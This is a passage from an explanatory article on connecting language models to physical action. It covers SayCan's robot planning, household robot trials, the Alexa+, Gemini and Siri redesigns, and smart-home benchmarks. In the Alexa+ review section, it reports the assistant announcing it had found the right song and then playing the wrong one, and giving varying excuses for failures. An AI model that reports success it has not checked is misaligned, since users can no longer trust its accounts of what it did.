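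The robot's real camera images look different from simulated ones, so the team used another neural network to make the simulated images more realistic. The resulting values still weren't usable as probabilities. For picking things up, they were around 0.2 when the skill was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1, which turned a raw value of 0.35 into an estimated 50 percent chance of success.

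SayCan used this learned estimate only for picking things up, though a reader of the paper's main text could easily think every skill had one. The estimate for driving somewhere depended on the distance. The estimate for putting an object down was always 1, on the assumption that the language model would suggest this only after picking one up. "Done" had a fixed value of 0.1.

Even for picking, the estimate came from one controller and the movements from another. The second, which succeeded more often, had learned by imitating 68,000 demonstrations that people recorded over 11 months by steering ten robots with virtual-reality controllers. The first controller's estimate was still useful because its main purpose was to rule out attempts that would fail with either controller, such as grasping a sponge that isn't there.

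### A spilled drink

Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The robot is standing at a table with an apple on it, and a sponge is on a counter across the room. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Skill | Useful next step? | Will it succeed now? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| go to the trash can | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
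| pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model rates "pick up the sponge" highest, but the robot has almost no chance of doing that from where it is, so "find a sponge" ranks first by a wide margin. Picking up the apple ranks close to last because the apple is within reach but useless for the task. The project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes a real case like this, in which the language model rated picking up the sponge highest and the success estimate changed the choice to finding one.

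Once the robot reaches the counter, the sponge is in view. The chance of picking it up might now be 0.85, and with a language score of 0.80 the product is 0.68. The program also blocks skills that the robot has just completed, so it won't search for the sponge again. After the robot picks up the sponge and brings it over, the language model might give "done" a probability of 0.85 and "put down the sponge" 0.06. Their fixed estimates are 0.1 and 1, so the products are 0.085 and 0.06, and the robot stops. The real system produced the same full plan for this request, which was to find the sponge, pick it up, bring it and stop.

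### The 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, on 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations. For each attempt, three people judged whether the chosen skills were right for the request and whether the robot had carried it out. Two votes out of three counted as a success. The results below, in percent, are from the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills. The last column gives the planning score when the program used only the language model's probability.

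| Type of instruction | Number | Right plan | Carried out | Right plan without success estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Vague nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67 | 47 | 53 |
| Vague verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93 | 87 | 93 |
| Answer depends on the robot's situation | 11 | 64 | 55 | 18 |
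| Requests written by the public | 15 | 87 | 87 | 67 |
| Many steps | 15 | 73 | 47 | 67 |
| All | 101 | 84 | 74 | 67 |

In a real office kitchen, the share of correct plans fell only to 81 percent, but the robot carried out just 60 percent of the instructions, so its planning transferred to the new room better than its grasping did.

The success estimate helped most with instructions that tested the robot's situation. These repeated the same request, such as putting a coke can on the far counter, with the robot in different places and sometimes already holding the can. With the estimate, correct plans rose from two to seven out of eleven. The estimate made no difference for instructions that spelled out the steps. This is what one would expect if it supplies only information about the state, though eleven instructions is a small sample to rely on.

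Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that grounding "nearly doubles the performance", but that is hard to find in their own results. Grounding raised the number of correct plans from 68 to 85 out of 101, though it did cut failures by half, from 33 to 16. They also tested a variant that roughly corresponds to Huang and colleagues' repair, in which the model wrote its steps freely and the program replaced each with the closest skill. This variant got 74 percent of the plans right, so SayCan's advantage over the best existing method was ten points. The paper gives no execution results for this variant or the ungrounded one.

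Of SayCan's planning errors, 65 percent came from the language model and 35 percent from the success estimates. On long tasks, most of the model's errors were stopping too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", and with indirect descriptions like a drink with caffeine. These were problems with the language models of 2022, and Ahn and colleagues reduced them by having PaLM write a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills. Replacing PaLM with an older model, FLAN, lowered the share of correct plans from 84 to 70 percent and the share of completed tasks from 74 to 61 percent. Better language models would therefore help, but they wouldn't fix errors in the success estimates.

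### Opening a drawer, and other limits

According to Ahn and colleagues, the skill list was the main bottleneck. Writing a label for a new skill is easy, but a good estimate of how often the skill works requires training for that skill, which takes far more work. When the team added skills for a drawer, the plans for all 21 test requests were right, but the robot completed only a third of the requests, often because it didn't open the drawer wide enough. The team had no learned success estimate for drawers and instead used a simple rule that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer, so the program couldn't predict these failures.

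Ahn and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew the location of every object, so "find a sponge" meant driving to recorded coordinates rather than searching. These recorded locations are much like the device list in the living-room example. If somebody had moved the sponge, the robot would have gone to the wrong place even though it had estimated a high chance of success.

SayCan had few ways to notice that a skill had failed. It estimated each skill's chance of success beforehand, but after running the skill, it added it to the plan whether or not it had worked. If the gripper closed on nothing, the next step could still be "bring it to you", and the robot could drive across the kitchen empty-handed. Ahn and colleagues point to later work called Inner Monologue, which adds success-detector reports, scene descriptions and people's answers to the language model's prompt so that the model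 can choose again.

The estimate also can't help when several skills are equally possible and the request doesn't include the fact needed to choose between them. For example, a robot asked for "a soda" in a kitchen with four kinds can reach all of them. The later GroundAct benchmark reproduces this situation. Everyday Robots, the company that built the robot, called the results exciting but said it was "a long way" from robots that can turn any instruction into concrete tasks.

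### From scoring skills to producing movements

Scoring every label before every step becomes slow as the list grows, and it limits the robot to sentences written in advance. *Grounded Decoding* (2023), by Huang, Xia and colleagues, multiplies probabilities for each token instead of each whole label. As the language model produces a plan one token at a time, a second model scores how well each possible next token fits the scene, and the program multiplies the two probabilities. After "pick up the", the language model may favour "sponge", while the second model gives the word a low score because the camera shows only an apple and a can. The plan can then contain sentences that nobody listed in advance, though the robot still needs a controller that can carry them out.

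Other groups had the language model write a program. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang, Huang and colleagues gave a model a few functions for detecting objects and moving the arm, and it wrote Python code that called them. Code can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic, so a plan can include "for each block on the table" or "ten centimetres to the left", which SayCan's labels couldn't express. *ProgPrompt* (2022), by Singh, Blukis and colleagues, added preconditions to such programs. Before taking something from the fridge, the code checks whether the robot is close to the fridge and, if not, sends it there. SHRDLU's grasping procedure worked in much the same way, but Winograd wrote it by hand.

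Most robotics companies now follow an approach that removes the list. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements directly. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) showed how to do this with a language model by writing each arm movement as a string of numbers, which the model learned to produce the way it produces words. The SayCan paper had reported a test of a simpler version, which fed the user's full request straight into the network that moved the arm and completed none of the 101 instructions. Later models succeeded with far more data and much larger networks.

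Some later robot models still divide the work roughly as SayCan did. In Helix 02, a model from the humanoid robot company Figure, one part handles language and planning while a faster part connects the sensors to the joints 200 times a second, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. But the model no longer chooses actions from an explicit table of multiplied scores, so it is harder to find out why the robot reached for the wrong thing.

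### Do current robots listen?

A robot can succeed at a test of instruction-following while making little use of the instructions. *LangForce* (2026) shows this with 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. A standard model succeeded 47.8 percent of the time, and the same kind of model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 percent of the time. The test scenes looked so much like the training scenes that a model could identify the task from the image alone. This makes other results on these tasks hard to interpret. For example, *VP-VLA* (2026) reports a record success rate of 53.8 percent, only about nine points higher than the model trained without instructions.

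A better test keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) does this with a real robot, for instance by asking it either to pick something from a drawer or to close the drawer. Pi0, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 47 percent of attempts at picking and 40 percent at closing. The paper's own model, which also learns to mark where in the image the action should take place, succeeded in 87 percent and 100 percent. Across all the complex tasks, Pi0 averaged 45 percent and the paper's model averaged 83 percent.

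Physical Intelligence measured how often its later model π0.5 followed instructions and, separately, how often it completed the task. In familiar conditions, it followed 86 percent of instructions and succeeded in 83 percent. In unfamiliar conditions, it followed 94 percent, but only 33 percent when the company left out training data from other robots in many other homes. Language training alone evidently wasn't enough to make the robot follow instructions in a new setting.

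General-purpose models show a similar gap between understanding a chore and choosing the action. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) tested several on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. GPT-5 recognized the main goal 92 percent of the time but identified the right action and object in the images only 29 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the right action and object 63 percent of the time. Stronger models have come out since, and the difference between these two suggests that this ability varies a lot between models.

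In September 2026 Figure published results from the largest recent test in real homes, covering 30 houses that its robots had never entered. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The robots completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model without Figure's training data on human behaviour, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The scoring was strict, according to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. But it had already practised the three chores elsewhere, and nobody gave it free-form requests. The result is good evidence that learned behaviour can transfer to new rooms, where SayCan lost 14 points, but little evidence about whether the robot would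 understand "make it nice in here, my parents are coming".

Robots have made more progress on tasks outside a fixed list. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a robot from the company Generalist that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it. The robot can also attempt a new task without further training after a person demonstrates it once for 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, so the demonstration mainly shows which task the person wants.

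Businesses that need a robot to do a particular job reliably still have to train it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which developers upload their own data and adapt the model to their application. This is much less demanding than SayCan's 11 months of demonstrations, but it serves the same purpose.

Household robots can now also handle the request to prepare breakfast that Huang and colleagues gave their models in 2022, at least under favourable conditions. In June 2026 a robot from the Chinese company GigaAI, told to prepare breakfast, took less than eight minutes to fetch bread, warm some fried chicken in the microwave and bring the food to the table. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that this took place in a model apartment, and that the first 100 robots had gone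 into household testing.

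## Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri rebuilt on language models

Voice assistants could use lamps, thermostats and speakers that already responded to software. The language model only had to send the right command, whereas a robot first had to learn physical skills such as grasping a sponge. In September 2023 Amazon showed reporters a new Alexa built on a language model. David Limp, then its head of devices, asked about his favourite football team, and Alexa answered and wrote a message to remind his friends about the next game. Rohit Prasad, who led the work on Alexa, told VentureBeat that the model was connected to "thousands and thousands" of devices and services, and that Alexa was now "grounded" in real-time knowledge.

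Amazon promised that a free preview would come soon. Customers waited until March 2025 for early access to the product, by then called Alexa+, and until February 2026 for the full American release, according to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026).

### What former employees told Fortune

*How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024), a *Fortune* investigation, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people who had worked on AI for Alexa. They spoke anonymously because of agreements they had signed. One said the model behind the demonstration had not met Amazon's criteria for release.

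A shortage of suitable training data was one reason. Customers had spent nine years learning to speak to Alexa in short commands, so Amazon had a huge number of sentences like "turn on the lights" and very few conversations. The team had to generate artificial dialogues, which could not cover all the ways people phrase a request. Amazon also needed examples for fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model for particular tasks. A former researcher told Goldman that Amazon had about a million, only half of them good, while Meta had used ten million for its Llama 3 model. The researcher blamed Amazon's slow in-house annotators, whose work Eric had also criticised.

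The second problem was turning conversation into action. According to a research intern, nobody had shown in the first months after ChatGPT's release that a model could switch on the lights when someone said "I can't see, turn it all on". A former manager from the smart-home group said in 2024 that even GPT-4o and the newest Gemini still struggled to turn speech into a correct API call. Another former employee said the results were inconsistent and sometimes invented, which made it hard to support many different devices. Models have since become far better at this.

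Amazon's organisation worsened a third problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at others. Alexa was split into large divisions, called domains, for the home, music, shopping and other areas, and each wanted to fine-tune the shared model for its own requests. Fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers that store the model's other learning, so training it on music requests could make it worse at controlling lights. A scientist from the home team said that finding a setting that worked for 12 domains was "almost a lottery".

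Former employees also described a dispute over what to do with the old Alexa. One manager concluded that Amazon would need to run two complete systems for a while, with the old one carrying out commands and the new one holding conversations. Senior managers rejected the idea, and the message was still to "burn the bridge" with the old model when Amazon laid this manager off in November 2023.

An Amazon spokeswoman disputed much of this and called the details "dated", although many of the sources had left the company within the previous six months. She denied that Alexa was a low priority and that privacy concerns had kept its team from using Claude, the model made by Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. She said Amazon had hundreds of thousands of AI chips. She declined to provide evidence of how the new Alexa used Claude.

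Alexa+ launched with Claude as one of its models, which is consistent with the denial but doesn't show which models the team could use in 2023. The technical complaints are better supported than most anonymous criticism, because Amazon engineers later described several of the same problems in public. The claims about priorities and internal politics still rest mainly on accounts from people who had left the company.

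### How Alexa+ chooses a function

In its account of the February 2025 launch of Alexa+, Amazon acknowledges that language models do not inherently support APIs and often give different answers to the same question. It built a system that sends each request to one of several models, including Claude and Amazon's own Nova, and lets the model make a series of API calls. For example, Alexa+ can book a restaurant table and then text the plan to a friend. If a company has no suitable API, Alexa+ can operate the company's website as a person would.

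This changed what outside developers had to supply. For the old Alexa, they listed phrases and mapped them to intents. They can now describe their service's functions and leave the interpretation of speech to Amazon's models, according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces*, a post on All Things Distributed by Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels.

Luu Tran, one of the engineers who rebuilt Alexa, explained the routing at an Amazon conference in December 2025, and Kazuya published a transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The running example came from a colleague, Sai Rupanagudi, who has someone come in to feed the dog, Daisy, and asks Alexa+ to send an alert if Daisy hasn't been fed by noon.

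1. The model first picks an "expert", Amazon's word for a group of tools that handles one kind of task. Notifications, reminders and the calendar are all plausible here. Tran considers this the hardest and most important choice, because the system can rarely recover from a wrong one.
2. It then picks one of the functions that this expert offers, such as creating a reminder.
3. It works out which inputs the function needs, including the time, the condition, how often to check, whom to notify and what the message should be.
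4. It finds the values. That requires knowing which dog Daisy is and which camera in the house covers her bowl.

Errors accumulate here as they did in Bicking's estimate for whole sentences. If each of four independent choices is right 99 percent of the time, all four are right only about 96 percent of the time.

Tran's team first tried to improve accuracy by showing the model sample requests paired with the correct API calls. This helped, so they added another example whenever they found a bug. Accuracy eventually fell because the prompt was overloaded and some examples contradicted one another, and the engineers had to remove many of them. They got better results by redesigning the functions so that their names made their purpose obvious. Even redundant instructions, such as telling the model to use "create reminder" to create a reminder, did harm.

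The household's device list caused a similar conflict. A model needs the list to handle a request like "turn on the lights." Without the right one, it may try to switch on a light that doesn't exist, or act as though a home with five speakers had 67. But the list also makes the model less accurate when somebody asks for music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, since solving one problem produced another elsewhere. The former employees had attributed this conflict between domains to fine-tuning, but here it arose from the prompt alone.

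In October 2025 Google launched its equivalent, Gemini for Home, which also divides the work. Anish Kattukaran, Google's head of product for the home, told The Verge that a tightly constrained version of Gemini handles household commands, while a more powerful system, Gemini Live, holds open-ended conversations. Google wants Gemini Live to run everything eventually. In its launch post, *Gemini for Home*, Google promises that someone upstairs can say they are about to cook and ask for "the lights by the stove", and the lights will come on in the kitchen below. Users can also switch off every light except those in the office, a feature Google says many people had requested.

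### Why the same command can fail the next day

When the old Alexa recognised the words "turn on the desk light", a template turned them into the same command every time. With a language model, the software usually samples, drawing each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose the request "start my coffee" has a 97 percent chance of running the coffee routine, a 2 percent chance of producing an apology and a 1 percent chance of adding coffee to the shopping list. With these invented numbers, the coffee machine would stay off about one morning in 33, even if nothing in the house or the request had changed.

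Developers can turn sampling off and always take the most probable token. This removes the random draw, but the model's input still varies from day to day. It may contain an earlier conversation, a new device or different instructions, and any of these can change which token is most probable. The company may also have replaced the model since the day before.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, explains the trade-off in Tuohy's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), an article for The Verge. Engineers could eliminate the randomness, but the assistant would then be worse at conversation and bedtime stories, which Amazon and Google also advertise. They can use strict settings for commands and loose ones for stories, but the software must first determine which the user wants, and it can also get that wrong.

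Riedl also suspects that models make mistakes when they write API calls, which template systems never had to do. If this refers only to syntax errors, it is less convincing for the newest systems, because constrained decoding prevents such errors.

Amazon has published one measurement of how much difference this makes, though for finding films rather than controlling a home. *From Demo to Production* (Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, 2026) describes a video search built for Alexa+, in which one component labels the parts of a request, for instance as a title or a person. A large general-purpose model sometimes labelled "Marvel" as a title instead of a film franchise, even when the prompt was identical. Its labels agreed 94.6 percent of the time over repeated runs and reworded requests, while those of a small model trained for this task agreed 99.5 percent of the time. The small model was also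 roughly 20 percent more accurate. Because the test included rewordings, sampling doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

Mehta and colleagues also prevent the model from inventing films by requiring every title to come from the Fire TV catalogue. The model may still reinterpret a request and rank the results. Pangu applied the same idea to database programs.

### Where the delay comes from

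Tran recalled that once the new Alexa was accurate enough, the team found it far too slow. People accept a pause when they type a question into a chatbot, but they expect a light to come on almost immediately.

A model can read its input tokens more or less together, but it has to produce its output one token at a time. With the models Amazon used, an output token took orders of magnitude longer than an input token. At, say, 100 output tokens a second, a 30-token tool call would take 0.3 seconds. Writing 150 tokens of reasoning first about what the customer might want would add 1.5 seconds. Reasoning often makes the answer more accurate, but Tran's team used it for debugging and turned it off in the live system.

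The engineers saved the most time by calling the model less often. If a booking required five small API calls, they combined them into one or two larger ones, which reduced the rounds of prediction. They also stored the results of processing text that stays the same between requests, such as the instructions and the list of experts. This works only if the unchanging text comes first, because any difference early in the prompt affects the processing of everything after it. The engineers also replaced long device identifiers with short ones before the prompt reached the model and restored the originals afterwards.

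Another method was to have a small, fast model predict which function a request needs, so that the system can start calling it while a larger model works out its own answer. This saves the customer some time if the two models agree, and the system discards the early result if they don't. The method is safe for read actions, such as looking up the weather, but people notice when a write action switches on the wrong light, so Tran warned that early calls must be harmless or reversible.

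Some requests don't need a language model. Tran gave "Alexa, stop" as an example and said that Alexa+ also contains many conventional machine-learning models for particular jobs. Mehta and colleagues' system answers simple film searches directly from the catalogue in 200 to 300 milliseconds, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Amazon thus found that a language model was the wrong tool for part of the work, although it didn't keep the whole of the old Alexa, which the manager in the *Fortune* story had wanted.

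It is hard to say how slow the assistants were in ordinary homes. *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026), in the home-installer trade magazine CE Pro, notes that nobody had an exact figure for Gemini's delays. According to Forkast, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy and Nilay Patel said on The Verge's podcast that they found Gemini slower than the old Google Assistant.

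### A coffee machine, a curtain and 135 tasks

In December 2025 Tuohy reported that Alexa+ had failed to run her coffee routine reliably since she upgraded, and that it gave a different excuse almost every time. Varying excuses would be expected from a model that samples its output, but they don't reveal why the routine failed. The old assistants had nearly always turned on the lights if she used exactly the right words, while the new ones were inconsistent at lights, timers, music and routines. But Alexa+ could carry out "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" by adjusting both the lights and the heating, and Tuohy named Alexa+ her smart-home software pick of the year.

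Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) is much more positive. Daniel Wroclawski, who has more than 70 connected devices, could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's official name. When he said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It also set up a routine for his garden lights from his description on the first attempt. He criticises the controls in the phone app as "buggy".

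Still, for weeks Alexa+ didn't recognise the motorised curtain in his kitchen, although he had added it to the app, and then one day it did. When he ordered an Uber, it got both his home address and his destination wrong. It gave the correct home address when he asked for it afterwards, so the system had the address but somehow didn't use it in the Uber request.

The technology reviewer David Pogue published the least favourable test, *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, in the summer of 2026. He tried 135 tasks, and Alexa+ got about half right. It handled calendar commands flawlessly, but it could only read the temperature from his thermostats, not change it. The app also classified a Sonos speaker as a light. When he asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", Alexa+ played Wes Montgomery, apologised, announced that it had found the right recording, and played Gerry Mulligan. After hours of work,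 he discovered that Alexa had listed his Spotify account as a free one, which can't request individual songs. Alexa+ had missed this restriction and then claimed success without checking that it had the right recording.

The failure rate of one half doesn't measure how often Alexa+ fails in a typical home, because many of the tasks came from Amazon's own list of things to try. Some of the tasks, such as writing songs and finding birthday presents, are things few people do every day. Amazon told Pogue that most customers have a different experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs.

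Reviewers who mainly wanted to give simple voice commands were less satisfied than those who enjoyed talking to the assistant. Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* (2026), from June, calls Alexa+ a massive leap forward that in some cases overshoots its goal. Martin Thalberg reported in November, in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), that he switched Alexa+ off after a week. Thalberg had used the old Alexa for years for lights, timers, shopping lists and the radio, and complains that Amazon spoiled exactly what used to work. By contrast, a home that has switched to Gemini can't return to Google Assistant, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

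### What Google and Amazon changed

Many of the errors described in Google's release notes from early 2026 concerned which device a phrase meant. In March, Google (2026) announced that for users with more than one home, "turn off all lights" would apply only to the home they were in. "Turn off the kitchen" would now affect only the lights. Google also began using manufacturers' data to identify lamps without "lamp" or "light" in their names, such as one its owner had called "Table Glow". Later that month, the company said Gemini had become much better at telling a "lamp" from a "light".

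A more capable model would not have been enough to solve some of these problems. A model can't work out which of two houses someone is standing in by reasoning alone, and it doesn't need to reason about what "Table Glow" is if it can look up the manufacturer's record.

Other fixes dealt with commands that the old assistant had handled for years. Google repaired recurring alarms and the snooze function, and stopped Gemini from mixing up morning and evening when setting alarms. It also reduced how often Gemini wrongly responded that it couldn't control the lights or play music, as The Tech Outlook's *Google releases new updates to Gemini for Home* reports. In April Google changed how custom routines run so that other household commands would interfere with them less.

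In March Google promised up to 40 percent faster responses to common commands such as "turn on the lights", and in April it announced savings of up to 1.5 seconds on commands for lights and plugs. Both figures are maximums, and without a baseline they don't show how long people wait now. The April figure does mean that some commands had been taking more than 1.5 seconds. In May Google moved the assistant to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, which can handle several requests in one sentence.

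Amazon concentrated on giving the model more device features and outside services to use. In July 2026 it introduced a toolkit that lets device makers connect features Alexa had not supported before. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) gives the example of a parent who says a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only cold water. Alexa+ then selects a cold enzyme wash, with an extra rinse and a slow spin, from the washing machine's 30 cycles. Whirlpool and Bosch are among the first companies to use the toolkit. For outside services, Amazon adopted the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to models.

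Amazon also reports that customers who upgrade use their smart-home devices almost 50 percent more in the first month and set up twice as many routines. IoT Insider repeats Amazon's claim of tens of millions of American users. These figures suggest that many people find Alexa+ useful, but they don't measure errors, and having to repeat a failed request also increases use.

### Thirty commands a day

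A 99 percent success rate would be excellent on most tests of language models, but it isn't very good for a light switch. If a household gives 30 commands a day and each has an independent 99 percent chance of working, the probability that all 30 work is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. At least one command therefore fails on about 26 percent of days.

| Each command works | Days with at least one failure | Failures in a year |
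|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | about 550 |
| 99% | 26% | about 110 |
| 99.5% | 14% | about 55 |
| 99.9% | 3% | about 11 |

The household would need a success rate of nearly 99.9 percent to have a bad day only about once a month, and about 99.99 percent to have one only once a year. In 2023 Amazon counted tens of millions of interactions with Alexa every hour. At ten million an hour, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 100,000 failures an hour.

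Real failures are not independent. If the whole service stopped working on one day in a hundred and ran perfectly on the rest, the average success rate would still be 99 percent. If the same number of failures all fell on one coffee routine that the household ran once a day, it would fail on 30 percent of mornings. Wroclawski's curtain was more like the second case, since it failed every time for weeks while his other devices responded.

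The old assistants failed often too, quite possibly more often than the new ones if one counts every request people would have liked to make. Luger and Sellen's participants had stopped making most of those requests and kept the few commands that worked. People can learn which phrases a fixed system rejects, but they can't learn to avoid a failure that happens at random one time in a hundred. Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan, whose research also found the newer assistants less reliable, told Tuohy that they would never match the accuracy of the old technology on basic commands. Jain thinks the real question is whether the wider range of requests makes up for this, as it did for Wroclawski but not for Thalberg.

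### Siri and App Intents

Apple announced a rebuilt Siri in June 2024, the same week *Fortune* published its investigation. According to Goldman, the new Siri would sound more natural, pass some questions to ChatGPT, use what was on the screen and eventually act across apps. In Apple's demonstration, a user asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and looked up its status. Graham, in Luger and Sellen's study, had to tell an earlier version of Siri who his mother was.

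The new Siri relies on App Intents, a framework Apple introduced in 2022, to act in other companies' apps. The developer declares each action the app offers, with a title, the types of input it takes and the code that carries it out. The developer also declares the kinds of things the app contains, such as notes or photo albums, and supplies a search function that finds them. If somebody asks to open the album from last summer's trip, Siri can select the "open album" action, and the app's search can help identify the album. In 2024 Apple added standard forms for common actions in areas such as email and photos and trained its models to recognise them, so developers who followed these forms no longer had to write sample phrases.

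An App Intent is thus similar to a function definition in a language model's schema. Users can phrase a request however they like, but Siri can do only what a developer has declared. Siri also depends on developers to declare actions before they can judge how large its audience will be, and the same dependence caused problems for Alexa's skills. Apple has an advantage because the declarations also make an app's actions available in Apple's Shortcuts app and in search, so they are useful even if Siri disappoints.

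Apple added typed requests and the link to ChatGPT to Siri before the end of 2024. In March 2025 it postponed the features that required knowledge of a user's own messages and apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later told employees that the first version had combined two systems, one for existing commands such as timers and one built on language models. This hybrid had not reached the quality Apple wanted, so the company rebuilt Siri on a single new design. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's own models would be based on Gemini models.

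In December 2025 Tuohy still described Siri as stuck in the previous decade. In the summer of 2026 Pogue expected the AI version to reach iPhones that fall, more than two years after Apple announced it. Meanwhile, the old Siri opened and closed Wroclawski's kitchen curtain without fault during the weeks when Alexa+ didn't recognise the curtain.

### Home Assistant tries the fixed command first

Home Assistant, a free program that people run on a computer at home, uses a hybrid design much like the one Apple abandoned. Its voice assistant, Assist, has a list of predetermined commands, mostly for controlling the home. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* explains that, by default, Assist tries to handle each request first and sends only those it doesn't recognize to a language model, if the user has set one up. For example, Assist can handle "Turn on the kitchen light"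 itself, but "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" needs the model.

Assist and the model have to share some information. If somebody says "add milk to my shopping list", Assist does it. If they then say "add rice", the model needs the earlier command to work out that rice belongs on the same list, so Assist passes it the recent commands. If somebody says "it's dark", the model may ask whether to turn on some lights and wait for the answer.

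Apple wanted much more from such a design than Home Assistant does, so Federighi's experience doesn't show that it can't work. Siri was supposed to combine personal messages, apps and conversation for everyone who owns a recent iPhone. Home Assistant's users set up their own devices, decide which ones the model may control, and can leave the model out. They also tend to enjoy fixing things, which a company that sells speakers to the general public can't expect of its customers.

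The language model remains slower, so Home Assistant starts speaking as soon as the first few words are ready. In its test with a small model on a home computer, this shortened the silence before the reply from 5.31 to 0.56 seconds. But the test request was for a long story about a frog, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly the assistant would turn on a lamp.

A fixed list makes ordinary household commands more reliable. Suppose a household gives 30 commands a day and the model succeeds on 99 percent of those it handles. Something fails on about 26 percent of days if the model handles all 30, but on about 5 percent if 25 of them match the list and always work. This is the best case, because fixed commands sometimes fail too, for instance when a bulb has no power. It also assumes that people keep using the expected words for most of what they want. The more they rely on being able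 to say "it's dark in here", the more of their commands go to the model.

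## Tests of language models in simulated homes

A reviewer who tests an assistant at home finds real failures, but can rarely explain them or compare models. When Alexa+ failed to recognise a kitchen curtain, nobody could return the house to the same state and try a different model. Researchers can do this with a simulated home, a program that stores the state of every device and changes it when a model sends a command. They can give each model the same request in the same starting conditions, include requests that are impossible to fulfil, and then check the final state of each device.

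### HomeBench and the missing air purifier

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, built 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions to go with them. Some instructions are valid, while others name a device that the room doesn't have or a function that the device doesn't offer. The model receives the state and functions of every device in the home. It has to write the correct calls, or `error_input` for anything impossible. These are some of the success rates, in percent, when the prompt also contained four solved examples:

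| Model | One device, valid | One device, invalid | Several, all valid | Several, all invalid | Several, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.8 | 88.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 87.1 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.4 | 11.1 | 48.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Gemma 2 was nearly as good as o3-mini at handling valid commands for one device but rejected only 11 percent of the impossible ones. It therefore acted on something that didn't exist in up to 89 percent of those cases, compared with at most 13 percent for GPT-4o. These are upper limits because a refusal in the wrong format also counted as a failure. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to set the air purifier in the storage room to strong mode and wrote a call to that purifier, although the room had none.

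The paper's abstract emphasises that GPT-4o scored 0.0 percent on invalid instructions for several devices. That was without the solved examples, which raised the score to 62 percent. The test set has only 97 instructions of this type. An instruction counted as correct only if the model got every part right, and GPT-4o handled many of the individual parts correctly.

HomeBench compares the model's calls with a reference answer, so small differences in format can count as errors. In one case, GPT-4o was marked wrong for writing `set_mode("fan_only")` where the reference had no quotation marks. Format problems appeared in about a third of GPT-4o's failures.

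### How SMH-Bench models a home

*SMH-Bench* (2026), which researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities published in June, checks what happened to the home instead. Its 1,100 tasks run in a simulator called HomeEnv, which represents a home at time t as

H_t = (R, D, φ, X_t, S)

R is the set of rooms, D is the set of devices, and φ maps each device to its room. X_t holds the devices' attributes, which are current values such as power, brightness or measured humidity. S holds their services, which are the operations that change those values, and the inputs each service accepts. An action a specifies a device, one of its services and the inputs. If the action is valid, HomeEnv computes the next state, H_{t+1} = T(H_t, a). If an action would set a lamp to 140 on a scale from 1 to 100, HomeEnv rejects it and the state doesn't change.

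Two details make the simulated home more like a real one. Rooms can lie inside other rooms, such as a bathroom that belongs to a bedroom, and one device can have several components. A ceiling fan with a built-in lamp has separate services, `fan.turn_on` and `light.turn_on`, so a model has to specify which part to turn on.

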